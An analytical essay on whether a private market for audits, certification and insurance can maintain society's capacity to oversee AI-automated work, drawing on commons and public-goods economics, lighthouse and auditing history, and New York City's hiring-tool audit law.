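# Whether a private market for audit and review can supply oversight capacity

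## Oversight capacity, audits and the claim that they form a commons

Oversight capacity is the stock of people, tools, access and authority that a society can use to check automated work and to stop or correct it. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers study it because firms now hand large parts of their software, paperwork and analysis to AI, and a firm that automates a job may stop employing the people who could tell good work from bad. Each firm may have sound reasons for the cut, but if every firm makes it, the whole economy may be short of people who can check the work. One reply is that specialist firms will sell audits and reviews to whoever needs them, much as accountants do for company accounts. To judge that reply, one has to know what such firms sell and which parts of oversight capacity anyone can own.

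### A stock and the reviews it yields

Suppose a company lets an AI system write changes to its payment software and keeps eight engineers to review them. The reviews they finish this week are a flow. The stock is what makes next year's reviews possible: the engineers' skill, tools, access to the code, and right to block a change. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003), which applies research on fisheries and forests to scholarly information, makes the same distinction between a resource system, such as a lake, and the units people take from it, such as the water a farmer pumps out. The flow can rise while the stock shrinks. With a good automated checker, the eight engineers will approve more changes a week, but the weekly count doesn't show whether they could still find a serious error without it.

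*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight capacity only for AI research and development, as the ability to understand that process plus the resources to control it, such as staff time and monitoring tools. The paper distinguishes this capacity from the oversight a firm achieves, since a firm with able reviewers may skip the review to save money. It defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. So a country can hardly get good oversight without capacity, but having plenty of capacity doesn't guarantee it.

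Access and authority are easy to forget when measuring oversight capacity. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026), which concerns AI agents that produce work faster than people can verify it, treats access to the underlying work as part of capacity. A reviewer who mostly looks at automated test results loses the ability to reconstruct what a change does and how it could fail. The same number of reviewers may work the same hours and keep approving changes while checking them less and less. On authority, European regulators do not accept a token human review of an automated decision, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. The reviewer needs the power to overrule the decision and enough knowledge to weigh the data behind it.

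Even a count of skilled people can mislead if it leaves out one of the roles that review depends on. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, give the example of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions rose by 59.8 per cent and its list of reviewers more than doubled, so capacity measured by reviewers alone grew faster than demand. But the number of area chairs, who reconcile the reviewers' reports and help reach decisions, rose by only 31.9 per cent, so the average load per chair rose from 11.6 papers to 14.1.

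Oversight capacity also wears out. Gan and Gan model next period's capacity as qK + u, where K is current capacity, q is the share of it that survives to the next period, and u is what new practice and training add. If, for illustration, q is 0.9 and new training takes four periods to count, an organisation that starts with a capacity of 1 falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training takes effect. To have at least 1 throughout, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372. Gan and Gan also cite a study of colonoscopy across several centres. In procedures done without AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before their centres introduced AI-assisted detection and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a different mix of patients or a change in effort may account for part of the fall.

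### Audit, assurance, certification and supervision

An audit is an outside party's examination of an organisation's claims or conduct against stated criteria, ending in a report. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, sorts checks by who makes them. A first-party check comes from the organisation itself or from a consultant it hires and controls. A second-party check comes from a party with an interest as a user, such as a customer inspecting a supplier. A third-party check comes from a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that third parties verify the safety claims of the companies that build the most capable AI systems and evaluate their practices against standards, with deep access to non-public information.

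Assurance is the confidence that an audit gives to those who rely on it. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, distinguishes two levels. A practitioner giving *reasonable* assurance reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then states an opinion. A practitioner giving *limited* assurance does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. The standard does not count consulting as assurance.

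Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale for AI audits. At the lowest step, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged the top two steps not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally. Readers therefore learn rather little from the word "audited" unless they also know which step the audit reached.

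A certificate is a third party's statement that a product, process or person has been shown to meet specified requirements. It carries no contractual or legal guarantee of its own, according to an ISO/IEC note reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*. Certifiers and testers can themselves be accredited, which means that an authoritative body has examined them. In Britain that body is UKAS. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) found that no UKAS-accredited organisation yet issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance.

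All of these produce a judgement at a particular date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its surrounding software or its users' behaviour can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose adding reviews after major changes and automated monitoring in between. Continuous supervision goes further because it includes power over the running system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes human reviewers with real-time access to logs and test results, clear routes for escalating problems, and possibly the authority to suspend the system. These reviewers may work for the firm or for a regulator, and they need a good deal of automation to keep up.

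An auditor's own powers are modest by comparison. Under the assurance standard, an auditor who cannot get enough evidence may qualify the conclusion, decline to give one, or resign. None of these steps stops a system by itself, and they have force only where a law, a customer or an insurer requires a clean report before the firm goes ahead. A firm that buys an audit therefore hires people and tools for a while and grants them some access, but the authority to halt the work stays with the firm or the state.

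### Who orders, pays and relies

Suppose a hospital wants to use an AI company's diagnostic system. The company is the *auditee*, the firm that examines the system is the *auditor*, and whoever pays for the examination is the *payer*. The hospital, its patients and perhaps its insurer are *relying parties* if they depend on the result without having ordered or paid for it.

Accountants usually count three parties to an audit and treat paying for it as a role that one of them takes on. ICAEW's *Three party relationship*, guidance from a professional body for chartered accountants, allows the audited organisation, the users of the report, or both together to engage the auditor. This choice matters because the auditor agrees the scope of the work and the form of the report with whoever engages it. If the hospital orders the audit, it can ask about the patients it actually treats, whereas an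 audit ordered by the company answers questions that the company agreed to.

Some relying parties cannot join the arrangement. When a company plans to publish the report on its website, the auditor cannot know who will read it. ICAEW advises auditors to accept such work only if they can identify a typical user, such as "investors", because otherwise they cannot tell which criteria would be suitable. The people whom a widely used AI system might harm are a less clearly defined group than investors, and many of them will never know that an audit took place.

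### Which parts are shared

Economists sort goods into four types by two properties, and oversight capacity has parts of every type. A good is *excludable* if its owner can keep others from using it, and *rival* if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Hess and Ostrom set out the four combinations. A doughnut is a private good, both excludable and rival. A country club is a club good, because it can turn people away but loses little when one more member uses it. An irrigation system is a common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep farmers from using it and the water one farmer takes is gone for the rest. A sunset is a public good, neither excludable nor rival.

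| | Rival | Not rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to exclude** | Private good: an hour of an expert's time | Club good: an audit report that only paying subscribers may read |
| **Hard to exclude** | Common-pool resource: the pool of trained reviewers from which any firm may hire | Public good: published knowledge of how systems have failed |

A good's category can change, because excludability and rivalry are matters of degree and depend on the technology and institutions of the day. *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods* (2022) attributes this view to Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent. For example, an audit report is a club good while a confidentiality agreement covers it, and becomes a public good when someone publishes it, even if its text stays the same. An expert's hour is the most stable case, and a market handles it most easily because one buyer gets it and nobody else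 does.

The trained pool is a harder case. It is not large in Britain, where the UK government estimates that 12,500 people work across AI assurance. A firm that trains a reviewer cannot easily stop a competitor from hiring that reviewer the next year, and the first firm then loses the reviewer's work. Nobody manages the pool either. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, a statement from the technology industry's trade association, lists among the sector's problems the lack of an agreed competency framework and of a professional body to set and uphold standards. Under Hess and Ostrom's distinction, the pool of AI reviewers looks closer to open access than to common property. A defined group has rights over common property and can keep others out, whereas nobody can exclude anybody from an open-access resource, so nobody has a reason to invest in its upkeep.

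Expertise differs from a fish stock because using it helps maintain it. Reviewers keep their skill by reviewing, and lose it when an automated system does the work instead. *Reformulating the Commons*, an essay in the same line of research, describes how heavy harvesting can destroy the stock that yields the harvest, but firms do not use up reviewers by using their services. The main threat to expertise is neglect, through too little practice, too little training, and too few of the junior posts in which future experts learn.

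### The commons claim, with numbers

In a commons problem, each party gains by drawing down or neglecting a shared resource, but all lose when everyone does so. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the claim that oversight capacity has this structure.

Suppose twenty firms each keep a review team that costs 1.0m a year. Each team saves its own firm 0.5m by catching errors before they do damage. It is worth a further 0.1m to each of the twenty firms, including its own, because it finds faults in software they all use, publishes its findings, and trains people who later work for the others. A team is therefore worth 0.5m + 20 × 0.1m = 2.5m, well above its cost. But its own firm receives only 0.6m of that, so it gains 0.4m by cutting the team, while the other nineteen lose a total of 1.9m.

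Each firm does better by cutting its team, whatever the other nineteen do. If they all keep their teams, the firm nets 1.5m a year by keeping its own and 1.9m by cutting it. If they have all cut theirs, it loses 0.4m by keeping its team and breaks even by cutting it. So every firm cuts, and each goes from netting 1.5m a year to netting nothing, even though no manager has misjudged the firm's own interest.

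The conclusion depends almost entirely on the figure of 0.1m for the shared benefit per firm. If that benefit were below 0.025m, a team would be worth less than it costs even after counting every firm's gains, and cutting it would be right. If it were above 0.5m, each firm would keep its team out of self-interest. The commons problem exists only between those two figures, and there is little evidence on where real firms fall.

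The existing work is mostly theoretical. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation that bears all the harm from its missed errors keeps enough human skill to detect 50 per cent of errors when its automated checker first fails. An otherwise identical organisation that bears only 30 per cent of the harm detects 23 per cent. Only this difference supports a commons argument. In the same simulation, an organisation with a much better checker detects just 21.5 per cent at the first failure, even though it bears all the harm. It lets its human skill decline because the checker is so good, and its own expected costs justify that choice. Low human skill therefore does not by itself prove that anyone is free-riding.

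*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) makes the broadest version of the claim that oversight capacity and audits form a commons. In its model, the scarce resource is the human ability to verify what machines produce, and firms that deploy unverified AI agents keep the gains while passing much of the risk to everyone else. The paper concludes that governments should treat verification infrastructure as a public good. That conclusion applies better to published failure data than to experts' working hours, which firms already buy and sell.

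The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who share a commons will inevitably ruin it unless a government or a private owner takes it over. Hess and Ostrom answer that this follows only if the users act alone, never talk, and cannot change the rules, and that field studies have found many communities that successfully cooperate, talk and change their rules. The twenty firms could try to do the same. If six of them signed a binding pact, each would receive 1.1m for the 1.0m it spends. But any one of the six would do better outside the pact, where it would receive 0.5m a year from the other five's spending and spend nothing itself. Somebody therefore has to write and enforce the pact, and that work is itself a public good that each firm would rather leave to the others.

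The example also assumes that a firm without a team goes unchecked. The market reply is based on the possibility that the firm could hire the same checking from outside whenever it needed it, for less than a team costs, in which case the cut might harm no one.

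## The argument that a market removes the problem

Suppose a specialist review firm offers its services to the twenty firms. Its fixed costs are 5m a year for senior reviewers, testing tools and a secure room in which to examine clients' code. Each client adds 0.1m in reviewers' time. If all twenty sign up, its costs total 5m + 20 × 0.1m = 7m, or 0.35m per client. A review that catches what an in-house team would have caught saves the client 0.5m, so at a fee of 0.35m each client gains 0.15m, whereas it would lose 0.4m by running its own team.

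So all twenty buy. They have cut their teams, as expected under the commons claim, but their software still gets checked, for 7m a year instead of 20m and without a pact that anyone has to enforce.

How much each firm gains from this depends on the benefits that firms share. If the specialist's reviews produce as much shared benefit as the twenty in-house teams did (20 × 0.1m = 2.0m for each firm), each firm nets 0.5m + 2.0m − 0.35m = 2.15m a year, more than the 1.5m it netted when everyone kept a team. If they produce none, each firm nets 0.15m. Either is possible. A specialist that finds a fault at one client can look for it at the other nineteen the next day, which no in-house team could do. But the specialist also sells its knowledge of faults, so it has little reason to publish that knowledge for firms that don't pay.

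Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their work, and this is most of the reason a specialist can be cheaper. A firm that ships one risky update a quarter can't keep an expert in that kind of risk busy, but a specialist with twenty such clients can. Specialists may also be more skilled, because examining difficult cases all year gives them more of the practice that keeps reviewers sharp. They lose that advantage if they leave the reviewing to an automated checker, which they may be as tempted to do as their clients were.

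### The five premises

The market argument is that firms that automate will pay for checking, because some of their errors harm them and others harm the customers, lenders and insurers they deal with. On this view, specialists compete for the work, and the good ones win it. When experts are scarce, their fees rise and more people train. So if one firm cuts its own review team, other firms can still buy the expertise they need. This conclusion follows only if five conditions hold.

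1. *Demand: those who buy oversight want as much of it as others need.* Otherwise the market can run smoothly and still supply too little. Suppose a fault would cost the twenty firms nothing and the public 10m. No firm has a reason to order a search for it, however cheap the search is.

2. *Visible quality: people can recognise good work and reward it.* If they can't, a rival may run a quick automated scan for 0.1m, issue a report that looks much the same, and take clients from the careful specialist. Once eight of the twenty have left, the specialist's costs are 0.52m for each of the remaining twelve. That is more than a review is worth, so the twelve lose their good auditor because of a choice the other eight made.

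3. *Honesty: payment by the auditee does not bend the findings.* If payment does bend them, more auditing produces more clean reports and no more safety. This could be worse than having no audits, because relying parties who trust a clean report may drop precautions of their own.

4. *Supply: higher fees bring forth more experts in time.* Without new experts, extra spending mostly raises the pay of those who already exist. If higher salaries pushed the specialist's fixed costs above 8m, its twenty clients would have to pay more than 0.5m each and would do better to go without. The words "in time" matter too, since fees that rise today do little for a firm that needs a reviewer this year if reviewers take ten years to train.

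5. *Plurality: no provider is indispensable.* If one is, every client shares its blind spots, and neither clients nor governments can credibly threaten to drop it for bad work. The firms have then exchanged a shared pool of reviewers that nobody looks after for a single company that nobody can do without.

Plurality is a problem for the reply because dividing clients among several specialists reduces the cost saving. Two specialists with ten clients each would cost 0.6m per client, more than the 0.5m that a review is worth, so these twenty firms can support only one specialist. A larger market eases this conflict, since a hundred such firms could support five specialists with twenty clients each.

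### Clubs and cinemas

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether private suppliers can finance a good that many people use at once. Paul Samuelson held that government has to provide such goods because people will understate how much they want them, hoping that others will pay. His view became the textbook one. The argument for a market draws on three economists who disagreed with him or with how others used his argument.

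James Buchanan introduced club goods to economics in 1965. According to Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, Buchanan wanted to explain how people arrange among themselves to share the cost of such a good. Essential Scholars (2023), in a chapter on Buchanan, uses the example of a swimming pool. Each new member lowers the cost for the others but makes the pool more crowded. The best number of members depends on the size of the pool, and the best size depends on the number of members, so Buchanan solved for the two together. The specialist's clients are in much the same position. A twenty-first client would lower everyone's share of the costs from 0.35m to about 0.34m, and existing clients would welcome new ones until reviewers were too busy to reach each client on time.

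Buchanan did not think this would work in large groups. In a small group, according to Marciano, he expected people to adapt to what the others do, bargain with them and sometimes follow a moral rule. In a large one, each person treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed and rationally declines to contribute. Buchanan accepted that some state action was inevitable in that case. Twenty firms that know one another might well form a club for reviews, but the millions of people their software affects could not, which limits how far the theory of clubs can support the demand premise.

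Demsetz (1970), in *The Private Production of Public Goods*, treated the problem as one of joint products. Clemson Economics' *The Optimal Supply of Public Goods* (2000), a set of lecture notes on the model, illustrates it with cattle. A steer yields meat and a hide, so it pays to raise another as long as the combined price of the two covers the cost. A public good differs only in that its buyers all use the same thing. If sellers can keep out people who don't pay, as cinemas can, competing sellers will keep producing until the buyers' combined payments for one more unit no longer cover its cost.

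Buyers, however, value the good differently. Clemson Economics points out that a seller who charges everyone an equal share of the cost loses the buyers for whom that share is too high, and may end up selling nothing. Suppose a review is worth 0.5m to ten of the twenty firms and 0.25m to the other ten, for a total of 7.5m against costs of 7m. At a single fee of 0.35m, the second ten refuse. The specialist's costs are then 0.6m for each of the first ten, so they refuse as well, and no firm gets a review even though the reviews are worth more than they cost. If the specialist instead charges 0.46m to the first group and 0.24m to the second, it collects exactly 7m and every firm gains.

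Econlib's *Public Goods* argues that sellers who can exclude non-payers will try to serve as many paying customers as possible and will charge some of them less. Film studios do something similar when they release a film first in cinemas, later for rental and eventually on free television. Auditors are well placed to charge clients different prices, since they can quote each client a separate fee and one client's report is of little use to another.

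Samuelson had a further objection, which applies even when a seller can charge. One more ship can use a working lighthouse at no extra cost, so any toll that keeps a ship away is wasteful. Demsetz's model avoids this waste only if each buyer's fee is low enough that nobody who values the good goes without it. That seems a reasonable hope for reviews, which take experts' time and ought to have a price, but less reasonable for their findings. Telling one more firm about a fault in software they all use costs almost nothing, and a specialist that charges for the warning will leave some firms exposed.

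### Lighthouses

The lighthouse was the standard example of something that only governments could supply. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1848 that nobody would build one for profit unless the state compensated the builder out of a compulsory levy, because ships at sea cannot be made to pay a toll. *The Lighthouse in Economics* (Coase, 1974) found a different history in British records. Between 1610 and 1675, Trinity House, the seamen's guild that was supposed to look after navigation, built no lighthouses, while private individuals built at least ten. Of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820, private individuals had built 34.

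The builders solved the problem of payment by collecting tolls at the ports. A promoter petitioned the Crown with signatures from shipowners who said they wanted a light and would pay for it. The Crown granted a patent, here a right to build the lighthouse and levy tolls on ships presumed to have benefited from it. Agents at the ports, commonly customs officials, then charged each ship according to its size and the lights it had passed.

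These ventures were risky. Henry Winstanley spent £8,000 on the Eddystone lighthouse, on a reef about 14 miles off Plymouth, and had taken in £4,000 when a storm in 1703 destroyed the tower and killed him. Two other men had a new lighthouse working there by 1709. Some owners did extremely well. When Parliament decided to bring all the lights under Trinity House, the owners of one lighthouse, the Skerries, received £445,000.

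Later writers objected that this was hardly a free market. Van Zandt (1993), in *Lessons of the Lighthouse*, concluded that government had a substantially greater role than Coase had suggested, even where private parties put up the capital. The state granted the right to charge tolls and made sure that ships paid them in port. Dunn, Bogart and colleagues (2021), in *Organizations and efficiency in lighthouse provision*, compared costs and charges in 1831, allowing for each light's location and characteristics. They found that private owners charged ships more than Trinity House did and spent more on collecting the money. One reason was that a single agent could collect for many of Trinity House's lights with about the same effort as for one.

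Coase's defenders have at least one supporting case in the Nore lightship, a vessel carrying a light that began operating in the Thames estuary in 1731. Candela and Geloso (2018), in *The lightship in economics*, found that it made a profit without government enforcing its fees, and that Trinity House later crowded out private efforts to build more lightships. Private supply was therefore possible without state-backed tolls, but one profitable lightship on the route into London is weak evidence that private suppliers would have lit the whole coast.

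An auditor can withhold the report from a client that doesn't pay, whereas a lighthouse keeper can't withhold the light. But the parties who rely on an audit are like passing ships, because they benefit from it and the auditor can't bill them. Lighthouse owners got paid because every ship eventually had to enter a port, where someone could collect the fee. For auditing to work the same way, firms must have to deal with someone who insists on seeing a report, such as a lender, an insurer or a large customer.

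### Audits that no law required

Lenders and investors have often played this part without any law requiring it. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling explained why a manager might pay to be watched. Suppose an owner-manager wants to sell shares. Outside investors expect the manager to waste some of their money, so they offer less for the shares. With invented numbers, they might pay 90 for shares that would be worth 100 under a perfectly trustworthy manager. If an audit that costs 3 persuades them to pay 96, the manager gains 3 by buying it. The investors don't have to ask for the audit, because the manager would get a lower price without it.

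The history of auditing fits this account fairly well. In 1983, Ross Watts and Jerold Zimmerman traced audits back through early English trading companies to the merchant guilds, centuries before any statute required companies to be audited. The economist George Benston found that independent accountants audited 82 per cent of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, seven years before the first federal securities law. This is good evidence that demand for audits can arise without a mandate. It is weaker evidence for the arrangement that AI companies use today, because the members of a guild or an early company often chose the auditors from among themselves, so the people who relied on the audit also controlled it.

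More recent studies have measured how much less lenders charge audited firms. In a 2011 paper, Michael Minnis used a large database of privately held American firms, which are not legally required to have their accounts audited. Firms with audited accounts paid interest rates about 0.69 percentage points lower than comparable firms without them, a difference of $69,000 a year on a $10m loan. Lenders also gave audited figures more weight when setting rates, with good reason, because those figures better predicted the firms' later cash flows. However, the firms chose whether to be audited, so well-run firms may have been both more willing to buy an audit and safer to lend to.

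Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman, also in 2011, studied the effect of choosing to be audited. In 2004 Britain stopped requiring audits for many small private companies. Credit ratings rose for the companies that kept their audits and fell for those that dropped them. The first group had audited accounts both before and after the change, so lenders learned nothing new about their books from the audits. But these companies were now choosing to be audited, and that choice marked them out as better risks.

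This result supports the market reply by showing that the market can reward a company for accepting scrutiny it could have avoided. But a reward for standing out is partly a transfer from the companies that don't, and it can be large even if the audit uncovers very little. Also, the relying party in all of this work is a lender or an investor, who has a contract with the company and can charge it for being opaque. A bystander who might be harmed by a faulty AI system has no comparable way to charge the company.

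Ship classification is a closer precedent for checking technology. In the 1760s, marine insurers and merchants at Lloyd's coffee house in London formed a society that surveyed merchant ships and graded their hulls and equipment in a printed register. Only subscribers could consult it, so it was a club good in Buchanan's sense, and the insurers who paid for the surveys lost money if a badly graded ship sank. Shipowners who thought the grading unfair started their own register in 1799. The two competed until both were short of money, then merged in 1834 to form what became Lloyd's Register. Users thus funded private inspection of a dangerous technology for generations, though the market had trouble supporting two inspectors.

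### The case for private oversight of AI

Those who want private bodies to check AI companies argue mainly that private verifiers are closer to the technology than a government agency, and that competition gives them a reason to keep their standards current. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* sets out both arguments fairly, though it is critical of the idea. Brundage and colleagues also want a mix of commercial and non-profit private auditors, partly so that society does not have to depend on governments having the expertise and agility to do the work. They answer the worry about trade secrets by noting that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential acquirers and product testing laboratories.

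In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman give some historical examples that support this argument. American railroads agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signals, and private bodies coordinated the internet's technical standards. But these were coordination problems. No railroad gains by keeping a different time zone once the others have settled on one, whereas each of the twenty firms gains by cutting its review team whatever the others do. Hadfield and Freedman themselves think that private governance soon reaches its limits without government backing, and they favour a scheme in which private verifiers compete for public licences.

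*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that a legislature set up a commission to license several private bodies, each with technical and legal credibility and independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own standards for safety and security, and a developer of advanced AI could choose one of them or none. A developer that chose one would be audited every year and receive a certificate. In return, nobody could sue it in tort (that is, claim damages for injury or loss) over harm that other people did by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would remain liable for harm from its own use of its models.

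Developers might all choose the most lenient body. As a safeguard, Ball proposes that if a lax body certifies a company whose models then cause a major harm, the commission can withdraw the body's licence, which also removes the protection of every other company it certified. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a body with careless clients. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the more concentrated the market is, the more companies each withdrawal affects. The safeguard therefore depends on there being several bodies. If one body certified all the leading developers, withdrawing its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits overnight, and the commission might well hesitate to do it.

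Ball expects expertise to be a difficulty because some of the people who could run such a body will come from AI companies and may own shares in them. He suggests making them sell the shares or limiting how many such people a body may employ. He also expects AI to automate tests and monitoring, letting small teams oversee far more than they could today. This might relieve a shortage of experts, though somebody would still have to be able to tell whether the automated monitoring worked.

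Catalini and colleagues make a commercial forecast that depends much less on a new licensing scheme. As AI makes output cheap, they argue, sellers will stop competing on output and start competing on their ability to guarantee it. They call this business "liability-as-a-service". A customer would pay for each piece of work an AI agent does, plus a premium that is higher for work that is harder to check, and the seller would pay for the damage if the work was wrong. Its most valuable assets would be records of failures, near misses and experts' reasons for rejecting work, because these make later checks cheaper.

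An early example is the insured voice agent that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, launched in February 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had certified it after simulated attacks that gave insurers a measured record of how it failed. Catalini and colleagues expect two arrangements to become common. In one, the platform that runs the agents also insures them. In the other, insurers carry the risk and specialist verifiers supply the measurements.

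Insurance addresses the honesty premise better than a plain audit does, because an insurer that overlooks a fault has to pay the claim, while an auditor still collects the fee. The incentive applies only to losses the policy covers, and a platform that insures its own agents has no outsider checking its work. Catalini and colleagues also see a threat to plurality in their own forecast. The best experts may gather in the few firms with enough capital to back their judgements, which would leave high-assurance verification to what the paper calls a "specialized oligopoly".

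The two proposals conflict over liability. Ball would use relief from lawsuits to attract developers into oversight, whereas Catalini and colleagues think firms want verification because they might have to pay for harm. Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern the development of a technology with so many uses, because judges and juries with no special expertise would write the first standards, plaintiffs would go after whichever company had the most money, and by most estimates only about half of the compensation awarded in tort cases reaches the victims. He would also accept narrower protection, such as one that excluded harms above 500 million dollars. But in either scheme a firm buys oversight because the law makes going without it more expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect a firm's spending on verification to fall to the lowest feasible level where harms are spread thinly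 and no one can make the firm pay for them.

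## Whether firms buy the oversight that others need

A firm will pay no more for a review than the review saves it. Suppose a review would cut the yearly chance of a serious failure from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and a failure would cost the firm 10m and outsiders another 90m. The review is worth 4 per cent of 10m, or 0.4m, to the firm, but 4 per cent of 100m, or 4m, to the firm and outsiders together. If the review costs 1m, a firm that calculates correctly will turn it down.

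Liability law can make the firm pay some of the 90m, but seldom all of it. People who never learn that an AI system harmed them don't sue, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from a Washington policy institute, describes how AI vendors also use contracts to cap their liability, which shifts the remaining risk to the businesses that use their systems and then to consumers. The vendor is often best placed to find a fault in its own system, but the cap gives it less reason to pay anyone to look for one.

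### Why the people at risk don't order audits

In principle the people at risk could pay instead. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and a review that costs 350,000 would be worth 100 to each of them, or 1m in total. No user will pay 350,000 for a benefit of 100. They could pool their money, but, as with the pact among the twenty firms, each would do better to let the others pay.

One large user can change this. A hospital group that stood to gain 400,000 would order the review by itself, and everyone else would benefit for free. So relying parties are more likely to pay when one of them has a lot at stake, like a bank that has made most of the loans to a business, than when thousands of people each have a little. Even the hospital group would need permission from the company whose systems it wanted reviewed, and it would mostly ask about risks to itself.

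A supplier with many large customers would rather not let each of them inspect it. In business software, the usual solution is a SOC 2 report, a format American accountants devised for reporting on a supplier's security and related controls. The supplier commissions one report and gives copies to its customers, so they don't each have to pay for an examination. But the supplier then sets the scope, within the format's rules, and weighs the report's cost against its own sales.

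### Paying for a search or for a certificate

A company may order an audit to find out what is wrong with its systems or to get a document it can show to somebody else. A thorough audit does both, but a company that only wants the document can get it for much less.

In the example of the twenty firms, a review has so far earned its 0.5m by catching errors. Suppose instead that catching errors brings in only 0.05m, and the other 0.45m comes from sales and loans that the firm wins by having a report. A perfunctory certificate, based on a questionnaire and a quick scan, costs 0.05m and brings in the 0.45m, a net gain of 0.40m. A real review brings in the full 0.5m but costs 0.35m, a net gain of only 0.15m, so the firm buys the certificate. Its managers know exactly what they are getting, so teaching them to recognise a good audit would not change their choice.

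This brings back the commons problem that the specialist seemed to have solved. If real reviews of all twenty firms give each firm 2.0m in shared benefits, each nets 2.15m a year. A single firm that switches to a certificate saves 0.30m in fees but loses 0.05m in faults found and 0.1m in shared benefits, so it gains 0.15m, while the other nineteen lose 1.9m between them. Once all twenty have switched, each nets 0.40m. If the reviews had no shared benefits, the switch would leave every firm better off and only outsiders worse off.

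The result depends on how much a thin report is worth to the firm. Leaving shared benefits aside, the firm would choose the real review if the certificate brought in less than 0.20m. That could happen if customers and lenders asked what the auditor had examined and gave little credit for a questionnaire, but it won't happen if a purchasing form only has a box for "audited".

### What a clean report covers

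Even a careful audit covers less than many readers assume. Auditors usually work from samples. Suppose an AI system made 10,000 changes to a company's software last year, 1 per cent of them faulty, and the auditor examined 60. The chance that the sample contained no faulty changes is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent. An annual audit also misses whatever goes wrong between visits, and an audit of the payment software won't find faults in the system that screens loan applications. If the auditor finds something serious, the client still decides whether to stop the process.

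Accountants have argued since the 1970s about a similar problem, which they call the "expectation gap": the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. The main dispute is over fraud. Under international standards, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole are free of *material* misstatement, whether from fraud or error, but many people assume that a clean audit report means nobody has been stealing. A common rule of thumb sets materiality at about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, so in a company that earns 100m before tax, an employee could take 2m without making the accounts materially wrong. The standards also accept that a properly conducted audit may miss a larger fraud, because the people behind it forge documents and cover for one another. An English judge, Lord Justice Lopes, described the auditor's role in similar terms in 1896,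 calling the auditor a watchdog but not a bloodhound.

Audits uncover few frauds. In a 2024 study of 1,921 cases of fraud against employers, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that external auditors were the first to detect 3 per cent of the cases, while tips exposed 43 per cent. Most of the victims had external auditors. These figures leave out any fraud that the prospect of an audit deterred, and many of the thefts were probably too small for an auditor of the accounts to look for. Still, the figures are a reason not to treat a yearly audit as a substitute for people who work inside the process and notice when something is odd.

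Poor work by auditors explains only part of the gap between what the public expects of them and what they deliver. In a 1993 study of New Zealand, Brenda Porter traced 16 per cent of the gap to auditors who fell short of their existing duties and 34 per cent to unreasonable public expectations. The other half came from duties the public could reasonably expect but no law or professional standard required. This half is a failure of demand, since auditors could do the work but the firms that hire them don't have to ask for it.

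### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best-documented test of demand for AI audits comes from New York City. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on their websites and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

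The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer could keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.5 without breaking this law, though the employer might well be breaking others.

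Employers also have considerable control over whether the law applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Two employers could therefore rank the same applicants with the same software, and only one would need an audit if the other gave a recruiter's opinion slightly more weight than the software's ranking. Outsiders cannot easily check how much weight the recruiter's opinion gets.

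For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, looking for audit reports and notices to candidates. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. After checking the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit.

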